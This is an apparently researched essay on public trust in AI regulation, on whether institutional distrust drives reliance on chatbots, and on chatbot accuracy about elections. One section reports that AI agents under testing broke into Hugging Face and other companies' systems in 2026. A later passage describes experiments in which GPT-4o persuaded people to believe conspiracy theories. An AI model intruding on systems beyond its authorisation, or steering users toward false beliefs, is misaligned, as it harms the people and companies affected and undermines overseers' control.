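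Existing polls show that the public wants a competent and disinterested regulator, but not that people trust any current institution to be one. Pollsters could test trust by describing a specific body, randomly varying who funds it and who appoints its members, and then asking about a decision that respondents would dislike.

Many people also have no firm view. When Verasight asked whom people would trust more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or the AI company Anthropic, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government, and 14% chose Anthropic. In the same poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, on a question that had no "not sure" option. Support for review is surely real, but some of the 89% might have chosen "not sure" if they could.

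### Trust outside the United States

In the best-known international comparison, Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford HAI reports that an average of 54% across the countries trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest share, at 31%.

| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|
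| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Malaysia | 73% |
| Mexico | 67% |
| India | 65% |
| Poland | 61% |
| Germany | 49% |
| Sweden | 46% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Hungary | 33% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

A high figure such as Singapore's 81% could mean that people rate their government highly, that they are hopeful about AI, or that they are careful about what they tell a pollster. Fear probably inflates some of the numbers, but it can't explain the ranking as a whole. Mexicans and Indians criticise their governments freely and still gave high scores, while Hungary scored only 33% and Turkey 48% even though both governments were pressuring their critics at the time. Researchers could measure the effect of fear with a list experiment, in which each person reports only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half the sample gets a list with the sensitive statement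 added, and the difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with it, without exposing anyone's answer.

Optimism about AI looks like a better explanation. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are also among the countries most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans are generally more nervous. People who expect mostly benefits from AI have less reason to worry about who regulates it. Sweden, a high-trust country, scored 15 points below Poland, a low-trust one, so the Ipsos question does not simply measure general trust in government. Survey methods also add some noise. Ipsos works mostly online, so its samples in poorer countries are more urban and educated than the population, and people in some countries agree more readily with a pollster's statements.

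Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries also covered trust in foreign regulators. According to Stanford HAI, a median of 53% across the countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People tended to trust their own country the most. Opinions of the EU varied even among its members, with Germans and the Dutch among the most trusting and Greeks and Italians among the least. The financial crisis hit Greece and Italy harder than Germany and the Netherlands, so the EU's rating on AI may partly reflect what people think of it for other reasons.

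Americans were nearly evenly divided about their own government in that survey, with 44% trusting it to regulate AI effectively and 47% not. 43% trusted the EU to do so. The 44% is 13 points higher than the Ipsos figure from the same spring. Wording could explain some of the gap, since Pew's "effectively" is more about competence and Ipsos's "responsibly" is more about motive, but the two surveys also use different samples and answer options. Someone could cite Pew to argue that Americans are split, or Ipsos to argue that they are overwhelmingly distrustful.

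The low foreign ratings for the United States and China matter because companies in those countries build most of the leading models. If other governments had to rely on American safety tests, as aviation authorities relied on the FAA before the 737 MAX crashes, most of their citizens would start out sceptical.

### How much regulation people want

American polls that ask directly about AI regulation find that most people want more of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens, conducted from 17 February to 20 March 2026, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. In October the University of Southern California survey found that 76% thought the government was doing too little, and Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more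 regulation and 12% wanted less.

Majorities in both parties said the government had done too little on AI in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, along with 72% of independents. Party loyalty may again explain some of the difference, because Republicans who gave this answer were criticising a Republican administration. The researchers also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump, her opponent in 2024, on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The parties may not yet have settled positions on AI for their supporters to adopt, in which case the present agreement could be temporary.

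Many people who like AI also want more regulation. Among those who expected AI to be very positive for the country, 43% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected it to be very negative. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who love the technology. So most of the demand for regulation comes from people who don't want to get rid of AI, and a regulator that tried to stop AI altogether would lose much of its support.

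Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans thought AI safety should be subject to rules, but people are less sure who should write them. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 54% said the government should create the rules, 53% said companies should draw up a shared set, and only 16% would let each company make its own. Balara (2025), reporting a Fox News poll of registered voters, found that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to AI but that voters were divided over who should regulate it. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that by the summer of 2026 voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test. In a Verasight poll, 80% of respondents would let the federal government block the release of a system found to be risky.

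Most of these people presumably belong to the majority that doubts the government's ability to regulate AI. The polls are consistent with the economic model in which such people accept flawed regulation as the lesser evil, but they don't confirm it, because the published results rarely show how the same person answered both questions.

Demand for regulation also looks weaker when people can say they are unsure, or when the question mentions something they might lose. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states reported by Stanford HAI, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. In an international poll by Ipsos and Google, 58% thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% chose protecting industries through regulation. Protecting industries is quite different from preventing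 disasters, so the result is weak evidence about support for safety rules, but it shows that a pollster can produce a majority against "regulation" by choosing which purpose of regulation to ask about.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's question about independent safety standards is a tougher test because it mentioned slower development, and 86% still supported the standards. In the same poll, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. But people may think slower development would hurt the companies rather than themselves, or would hurt no one, since 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll already thought AI was developing too fast. No comparable poll has asked whether people would give up a model they use at work, as an emergency halt would require.

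People can also want AI regulation without considering it a priority. When Navigator Research asked which five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI, about the same as crime and taxes, while 61% included inflation, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% health care.

### Did the hacking incidents of summer 2026 change opinion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had also entered outside companies' systems during tests. If a single event could destroy trust in AI companies or their regulators, this one plausibly could. The table lists the questions that pollsters asked in nearly the same form before and after it.

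| Question | Pollster | Before or during the incidents | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI is among the top five issues for president and Congress | Navigator Research | 7% (December 2025), 11% (August 2026) | 16% (September 2026), 21% (October 2026) |

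The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good grew by 11 points in the year before the incidents, then stayed level, within the margin of error, in the six months that included them. Demand for regulation rose by six points over ten months, but it had already been rising. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Over the same year, the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, mostly because fewer people said they didn't know enough to judge. Much of the public had therefore turned against the industry before any of the break-ins.

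The clearest change is in priorities. AI gained four points as a top-five issue in the eight months to August and ten points in the next two months. Something in late summer probably got people's attention, but it's much harder to say what. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the same period, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, the president rejected the idea, and data centres became an issue in major races before the midterm elections. Each of these could have put AI on voters' minds, and the incidents could have contributed indirectly, for example by prompting some of the calls for a slowdown.

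Comparing different pollsters' results doesn't reliably show how opinion changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center put demand for regulation at 65% in early 2026 and the University of Southern California put it at 76% in October, but this 11-point gap is not good evidence of a rise. Quinnipiac had already found 74% in March, while the Annenberg survey was still running, on a question that offered no middle answer. Polls on the pace of AI appear to show concern falling, but that comparison is equally unreliable. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. The incidents are unlikely to have made people less worried.

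None of the repeated questions in the table measures trust in a regulator. Pew's questions on confidence come closest, and its latest figures date from February. The incidents could have raised or lowered that trust, since people might conclude that only the government could control the companies, or that it had failed to do so. The effect is hard to isolate because, as with the Dutch benefits scandal, the whole country heard the news at once. The best remaining method would be to find a survey that was already under way when the news broke and compare answers given just before with those given just after. That could capture the reaction to the first break-in, but not to the disclosures over the next several weeks.

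## Do people turn to AI when they stop trusting institutions?

After the CIA's vaccination ruse, parents in the most affected parts of Pakistan took fewer sick children to qualified doctors and more to spiritual healers. People who lose faith in an institution still need the help it gave, so they look elsewhere, and for many people a chatbot is now the easiest place to look. If a collapse of trust sent people to AI, they would depend more on the technology that the distrusted government was trying to regulate. But they could also distrust AI as they do the officials and companies they have stopped believing, and avoid it.

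The evidence is mixed. People become more willing to hand a decision to AI when the alternative is a particular leader or government they oppose. People who distrust government in general mostly trust AI about as much as others do, or slightly less. These effects are mostly small, and none of the studies below followed the same people through a trust collapse to see whether they used AI more afterwards.

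### What the two hypotheses predict

Under the substitution hypothesis, people who distrust human institutions rely more on AI because a machine looks neutral. It belongs to no party, has no career to protect and can't take a bribe. Under the spillover hypothesis, distrust of institutions spreads to AI, so trust in the two rises and falls together. Most people can't inspect an AI system, so they may judge it by the companies that build it and the officials who are supposed to keep it safe.

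The two hypotheses predict opposite results in a survey that asks a few thousand people how much they trust the government and how much they trust AI. If substitution is right, people with low trust in the government should have high trust in AI, and if spillover is right, they should have low trust in both. If the two kinds of trust are unrelated, people are probably judging AI on other grounds, such as how well it has worked for them.

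A poll showing that AI is more popular than politicians isn't enough to establish whether people turn to AI when they stop trusting institutions. Politicians are unpopular in many countries, and the people who trust AI may be the same people who trust politicians.

### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed about 1,000 people around the world every two months in 2025, in a series called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* summarises seven rounds with more than 6,000 people and reports trust of 55% in AI chatbots and about 34% in AI companies. Chatbots rank above civil servants, corporations and faith leaders, and below only family doctors and public research institutions.

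The index also states that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, but 58% is most likely the share who trusted their own chatbot in one survey round, which somebody later reworded as a comparison. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, also gives two separate shares, 58% and 30%. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* puts the share who trusted their chatbot lower, at 50% over three rounds.

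The wording matters because two separate shares don't show how many individuals trust a chatbot more than a politician. If 58% of people trust their chatbot and 28% trust their officials, the proportion who trust the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts the chatbot, to 58%, if nobody does. If the two kinds of trust were unrelated, it would be about 42% (58% of the 72% who don't trust officials). Substitution predicts a higher figure and spillover a lower one. The project has published its data, so anyone could calculate the real figure, which would test the hypotheses far better than the headline does.

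The project recruits participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research. Prolific gives each region a quota in proportion to its population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, supplies 8.5% of the sample. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country, but in regions where participants are hard to find, anyone can join until the places run out. Participants spend about half an hour on an online discussion platform, in one of seven languages. The sample matches the world by region but not by income, education or interest in technology, and about half of the participants use AI daily by choice. The results probably describe people who are already comfortable online, and overstate how much the world as a whole trusts chatbots.

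The trust gap between chatbots and AI companies is a problem for a simple version of spillover, because many people evidently trust a product without trusting its maker. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that the two questions differed, with participants rating chatbots on acting in their best interests and companies on doing what is right. A user may also have had hundreds of helpful answers from a chatbot, while most people know the company mainly from the news.

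Trusting a chatbot is also different from wanting it to govern. Only about 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Surveys by IE University in Spain seemed to show that about half of Europeans favoured replacing members of parliament with AI. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) points out that the question was about cutting the number of members and giving their seats to an AI. Some people may have agreed because they wanted a smaller parliament.

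Americans look much more sceptical of AI in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% were not very or not at all confident. Trust in federal information has fallen since 2024, but it was still between 11% and 18% on the six subjects in the survey. If Americans had been moving their trust from federal agencies to chatbots, confidence in AI should have been higher than 9%.

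The 9% may be closer to the global 55% than it looks, because it leaves out people who gave a middling answer. About 42% of respondents were in neither of AP-NORC's groups, and adding them to the 9% brings the total to roughly half. AP-NORC's sample is better than Prolific's because its panel selects people at random instead of letting them sign up. But its interviews began within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made people warier of AI than usual.

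### When AI would replace a leader people oppose

*Ad Machina* reports an experiment that tested whether distrust makes people more willing to accept AI. In the summer of 2024, the researchers asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the base interest rate, a decision that belongs to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed the bank's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully link Powell to either party while keeping the person, the bank and the decision the same.

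People were more willing to let AI set the rate after reading that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. Some respondents must have ignored the message or already known about both appointments, so the researchers also estimated the effect on people whose view of Powell it changed. The simplest version of this estimate divides the difference between the two groups by the share of people whose view changed. Among those people, seeing Powell as the other party's choice raised support for AI by more than 45%. This is the best evidence for substitution because the messages were randomly assigned. But a 45% rise from a low starting point could still leave most people opposed, and the experiment tested partisan dislike of one official, which someone can feel while still trusting the central bank.

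In *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders*, Spatola and MacDorman (2021) reported a similar result from two experiments and a follow-up study. People were more willing to accept artificial decision-makers in politics and security when they considered their own leaders untrustworthy, disappointing or immoral. Anxiety about the state of the world also made them see artificial agents as reliable replacements for human leaders. Spatola and MacDorman draw partly on attachment theory, which holds that frightened people look for a dependable figure to lean on. The paper appeared in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so few participants had any experience of the kind of machine they were judging, and it is easier to imagine that a machine is dependable before seeing it make confident mistakes.

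Israel's 2023 political crisis was a chance to look for the same effect outside an experiment. A new right-wing government planned to weaken the courts, and large protests followed. In *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis between 3 and 5 April 2023 and compared the right with the centre and left combined.

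| Average score | Centre-left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the government (0–100) | 11.6 | 48.8 |
| Fear of harm from the government's decisions (1–6) | 4.58 | 3.42 |
| Fear of harm if the government's decisions use AI (1–6) | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| Support for using AI in government decisions (1–6) | 3.14 | 2.85 |

People on the centre-left feared the government far more than they feared AI, while people on the right feared both about equally. Although the two groups felt very differently about the government, the centre-left's support for AI was only 0.29 points higher than the right's, and still below the midpoint of the scale.

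Gur and colleagues had expected the left to be more favourable anyway, because left-leaning people tend to be more open to new things. Their survey can't separate this explanation from dislike of the government, since nearly everyone who opposed the government was on the centre-left. Within the centre-left, people who felt unable to influence the country's decisions supported AI more, which fits the idea that people turn to AI as a substitute for institutions they don't trust. Warmth towards the government made no significant difference to support within this group once other attitudes were held constant, but most of the group felt so little warmth that there was little variation to study.

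A British survey is evidence that being in opposition matters more than being on the left. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, questioned Britons in November 2024, four months after the Labour Party returned to power. People on the right were more favourable to AI in parliament, both for helping members of parliament (MPs) and for deciding in their place. The Israeli left and the British right have little in common except that their opponents were in government. But Pickering and colleagues suggest that conservative Britons may associate AI with economic growth, and their survey can't rule out that explanation.

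Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, make the broadest claim for substitution. They argue that people who distrust other people rely on AI instead because it seems more neutral or competent, and they call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university to choose a guide for each of 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. The options were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. The students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time, mostly for factual questions.

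The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict which students would choose AI in three of the situations where it was popular. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it, but the predictions were barely better than guesses. On a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.54, 0.61 and 0.63. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise another measure, average precision, on which the models scored between 0.86 and 0.88. That measure is high whenever most people make the same choice. Students chose AI about 74% of the time in the situations where it was popular, so random guesses would have scored about 0.74. Distrust of priests and classmates is also quite different from distrust of a parliament or a regulator. Deferred trust may still be the right idea, but this study hardly supports it.

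### When people distrust government in general

Pickering and colleagues surveyed 990 Britons and 2,117 Japanese to compare attitudes in two parliamentary democracies, and their main results favour spillover. Respondents said how far they would support AI that helps MPs make better decisions, and AI or robots that make decisions for politicians. They answered from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and rated their trust in the government from 1 to 7. The table shows how much support rose with each point of trust among people of the same age, sex, education, ideology, appetite for risk and trust in other people.

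| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for AI helping MPs | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Average support for AI deciding for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| Extra support for AI helping MPs, per point of trust | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Extra support for AI deciding, per point of trust | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.05 |

Britons with the highest possible trust in the government scored about 0.6 points higher on AI helping MPs than those with the lowest. The difference is modest, but it runs against the idea that people turn to AI when they distrust institutions. Trust made no detectable difference to whether Britons would let AI decide in place of politicians, but nearly four in five gave the lowest possible answer, which left little variation for trust to explain.

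The link between trust and support became weaker when Pickering and colleagues also held constant how much people feared AI and how beneficial they thought it was. In Britain it fell from 0.10 to 0.05 for AI that helps MPs. Spillover would produce this pattern if distrust of the government makes people more afraid of AI and that fear lowers their support. The same pattern would appear if some people are more optimistic than others and so trust both governments and new technologies more.

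König's survey of 1,115 people in Germany is weaker evidence than it first seems that distrust of institutions spreads to AI. It covered six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to standing for election. Support fell as the AI's authority grew, and only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of the scale. People with a populist idea of democracy, in which politics should carry out the true will of the people as directly as possible, were more opposed than others to AI replacing politicians. Populists tend to distrust political elites, which might explain their opposition, but König measured populist ideas separately from discontent with politics, and discontent made little difference. People who were less satisfied with German democracy were, if anything, slightly more willing to see AI replace politicians. Low trust in institutions had a similarly weak effect when König tested it without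 the other measures of discontent. König concludes that people are very unlikely to call for AI to rescue them if political support erodes further.

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) is a more direct test because it covers AI systems from two rival countries. The researchers surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, asking them about the Chinese system DeepSeek and the American system ChatGPT. They measured cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and affective trust, an emotional confidence that includes being willing to share one's worries with it. If distrust of institutions pushed people towards AI that those institutions don't control, distrustful users should have preferred ChatGPT.

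| Average score (1–5) | People with low institutional trust | People with high institutional trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.81 |
| Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Affective trust in DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| Affective trust in ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 |

"Low" and "high" here mean one standard deviation below and above the average. Distrustful users rated both systems lower than trusting users did. The difference was larger for DeepSeek, so its advantage over ChatGPT nearly disappeared among distrustful users.

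This evidence has several weaknesses. The questions on institutional trust were about the government's handling of AI, such as whether the officials in charge of it are trustworthy, so some link with trust in AI was almost inevitable. People who tend to agree with any statement would also score high on everything. Most of the sample were students, and some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government or to praise an American product whose use China restricts. Still, none of these problems obviously explains why distrustful users didn't rate ChatGPT higher.

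Some American results show no clear relationship between distrust of institutions and views of AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that people who distrusted institutions were not necessarily more opposed to developing AI. In one study in *Just the Facts* (2026), a paper on using AI conversations to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, 1,290 people who held such a belief rated their trust in generative AI at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the 1,828 people who did not. Conspiracy theories usually accuse powerful institutions of lying, so the two groups' ratings should have differed more if distrust strongly affected people's views of AI.

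### What could reconcile the findings

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up relative and absolute trust. Suppose a scandal halves people's trust in a regulator and slightly lowers their trust in AI. Distrust has spilled over to AI, yet people may now trust AI more than the regulator. The Chinese survey has roughly this pattern. People with low institutional trust scored about 2.9 on that scale and gave ChatGPT 3.4 for competence, while people with high institutional trust scored about 4.4 and gave ChatGPT 3.6. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different questions, but the distrustful users ranked ChatGPT above their institutions while trusting it less than other people did.

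Comparisons between countries fit this too. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) reports an experiment in Singapore, a high-trust country, where participants rated their trust in information from the government at 5.45 out of 7, from news outlets at 5.01 and from AI at 4.51. The AI rating is close to the 4.1 or 4.2 in the American conspiracy study, so AI came last mainly because trust in the Singapore government was so high. Gur and colleagues cite a similar result from medicine, where people who trusted the medical system preferred a human physician to an AI and people who distrusted it had no preference.

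Relative trust probably matters more for what people do. Someone who thinks the safety agency is corrupt may ask a chatbot whether a new AI model is safe, even without trusting the chatbot much. The substitution hypothesis is about reliance, so it could be right about behaviour even if the spillover hypothesis is right about attitudes.

Whom people distrust seems to explain more of the remaining disagreement. In *Ad Machina*, AI would have replaced one official whom people associated with the other party, and in Israel it would have limited a government that half the country opposed. In cases like these, AI can look like a neutral referee. But someone who distrusts the whole system has reason to think that the officials and companies they distrust would control the AI. In an experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants rated their trust in the government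 at only 3.0 out of 7, and 49% wanted their government to use less AI, while 19% wanted it to use more.

That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. König's dissatisfied Germans leaned slightly towards AI. Gur and colleagues cite research by Noah Castelo, who found that people in more corrupt countries are more supportive of AI decision-making, even though corruption is a reason to distrust a whole system. Perhaps people who expect officials to take bribes care more that a machine can't take one than about who owns the machine. But poorer countries tend to have both more corruption and more optimism about AI, so Castelo's finding may reflect that optimism rather than a response to corruption.

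If substitution is mostly partisan, it may not last. Americans' trust in the government switches sides when the presidency changes parties, and support for replacing officials with AI might do the same. A politician who proposed handing a decision to AI could win over the opposition party's voters, then lose them if their party won the next election.

Support for AI depends on whether it advises a person or makes the decision itself (delegation), but this difference doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Delegation is unpopular almost everywhere. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, which found that people thought AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers and consistently rejected fully autonomous AI decisions. But *Ad Machina* found substitution and Pickering and colleagues found spillover in Japan,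 though both studies asked about delegation.

People who have lost faith in a health agency might ask a chatbot about a vaccine long before they would vote to let AI run the agency, so the difference between consulting AI and wanting it to govern matters for predicting how far substitution could go. Private consultation needs no law or majority, and the agency would have trouble noticing it. It is also the least studied kind of substitution. Except in the study of Colombian students, these researchers mostly asked people what they thought of AI in government, not whom they would consult in private.

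The samples probably bias the results towards substitution. People who distrust almost everything are unlikely to join an online survey panel, and a survey that misses people with low trust in both government and AI will underestimate the correlation between the two. Pickering and colleagues also dropped about a quarter of their British respondents and a fifth of their Japanese ones for leaving questions unanswered. But online samples can't fully explain the evidence for substitution, because the studies in Britain, Japan, Germany and China also used them and found spillover or only weak signs of substitution.

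All these surveys compare different people at one time, whereas a trust collapse changes the same people over time. Comparing different people and tracking the same people can give different answers, as they did in Devine's study of Swiss views on social spending. If opinions of AI are as stable as those views were, a scandal would not change most people's opinion of chatbots. On the other hand, people who relied on an institution until recently might need a replacement much more urgently than people who never trusted it and made other arrangements years ago.

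## Can AI advice do the work of a trusted institution?

People who have stopped believing an institution may well ask a chatbot instead, but whether that replaces the institution depends on what it did for them. An American state's election office is a useful example because several groups tested chatbots on election questions before the November 2026 midterms. The office tells supporters of every party the same thing about how to register and when to vote, so they have one less thing to argue about. If it publishes a wrong deadline, voters can take it to court or vote against the politician in charge. Once it certifies a result, the winner takes office even if the loser's supporters don't believe it.

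The office therefore provides accurate information, a shared answer, binding decisions and someone to hold responsible. A chatbot could be excellent at providing the information and still be unable to settle an argument, make a binding decision or answer for a mistake.

### Accurate information

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, June 2026) tested six models with 2,400 prompts about voting in ten states, half in English and half in Spanish. For ordinary questions, the researchers compared each response with a full answer they had written beforehand from official sources. In English, 71% of responses were accurate and complete, and 12% were wrong or outdated, including two that gave the wrong date for Election Day. Most of the rest were correct but left out something that could lose a person their vote, such as a required step. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate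 and complete. GPT-5.5 did best in English, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%. These figures probably overstate the usual error rate, because the researchers chose states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits. They also asked each question only once, and a chatbot's answers can vary between tries.

AI answers have become more accurate, at least on some questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and in none from either in early 2026. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers. A voter who relied on such an answer might not learn about the candidate they would have preferred.

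The most negative result comes from Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is hard to interpret because an answer with no factual errors could fail for citing a poor source.

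| Test | Date | Chatbots | Election answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | 2 | 6.9% and 8.2% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | 2 | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 4 | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 6 | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |

The table shows that error rates depend heavily on the question and the chatbot, and most users have no way of knowing the rate for their own question. It doesn't show a trend, because the tests used different questions, models and definitions of an error.

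People could also be worse informed without a chatbot. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have advised them to use an internet search instead of a chatbot, but the tools had since become more accurate. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports randomised trials with about 2,900 people in which talking to a chatbot about political issues improved people's knowledge as much as searching the internet. So for information alone, AI advice is already about as good as what most people would otherwise use.

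In these tests, the researchers graded answers mainly against official sources, so a chatbot counted as accurate if it agreed with the institution. That is the right standard for a registration deadline, which the state sets. But relying on official sources is a bigger limitation for distrustful people than for ordinary voters, because trust often collapses because an institution was wrong or withheld information. In 1995, a chatbot that relied on official sources would have told British shoppers that beef was safe and left out the same conditions that ministers did.

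AI companies' efforts to make chatbots more accurate also tie the chatbots more closely to institutions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT now draws on voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local election officials. This could give official information to people who would never visit a government website but are happy to ask ChatGPT. But if a state stopped publishing reliable information, ChatGPT's answers about that state would get worse too.

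A chatbot would be less able to advise on the safety of AI models. The evidence on whether a new model can help somebody build a weapon is mostly in confidential test reports, which other chatbots cannot read. A chatbot can summarise what the developer and the regulator have published and point out gaps or contradictions, but it can't tell a user whether the unpublished evidence is reassuring. The chatbot may also be made by the company the user is asking about.

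### A shared answer

An election office gives two neighbours the same answer to the same question, but chatbots may not. News Times (2026) reported that in Forum AI's test, the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned to the political left, and those from Grok mostly leaned to the right. Users can choose the chatbot that suits them, as they already do with newspapers. Answers can also differ between users of the same chatbot. Fortune (2025) described an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers from the 2024 American election, which found the chatbots sensitive to steering. Other MIT researchers are now studying answers from the 2026 campaign. They said in Tiffany Hsu's New York Times article, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias, but that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

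The Collective Intelligence Project found that 44.5% of participants in its global surveys felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, while 4.8% felt less certain. If two people on opposite sides of an argument each ask a chatbot and both become more certain, their argument becomes harder to settle. The project warns that a chatbot can reinforce a false belief just by being consistently agreeable, without producing any false information.

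However, the survey doesn't show that this happened. People described their own feelings, and nobody checked which beliefs they had in mind or whether these were true. Somebody who suspected that a news story was fake would have good reason to feel more certain after a chatbot confirmed it. The survey results also conflict with how chatbots answered leading questions in the June election test. De la Fuente and colleagues asked about false or misleading claims, such as rumours of voting by non-citizens, in a way that invited the model to agree. All six models refuted most of the claims, and none endorsed more than 4% of them. The test stopped after one answer, though, and a user who keeps pushing might get a more agreeable one.

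*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI can bring people closer to the facts. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. One group then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of the theory, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated subject. In the first group, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. About a quarter of the believers in that group ended up doubting the theory more than they believed it. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

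Later experiments support the result and help to explain it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about equally well either way. *Just the Facts* traces the effect to the model's evidence, because the model had little or no effect when researchers told it to persuade people without using facts.

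These findings are encouraging for institutions as well as AI. If the evidence is what persuades people, a health agency could in principle have the same conversations, but no agency has enough staff to answer millions of people's specific doubts one at a time. AI does this better than any existing institution, and its answers seem to persuade even people who think institutions lie to them.

But the same technique can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had about 2,700 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others. A version without safeguards was as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version did nearly as well. Participants also rated the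 model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. However, a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead.

The hopeful and worrying results differ mainly in what researchers told the model to do. In ordinary use, the company sets the general instructions and the user chooses the topic, and neither is necessarily trying to correct the user's mistakes. The debunking experiments show that chatbots can support shared beliefs, but the Global Dialogues survey is weak evidence about their usual effect.

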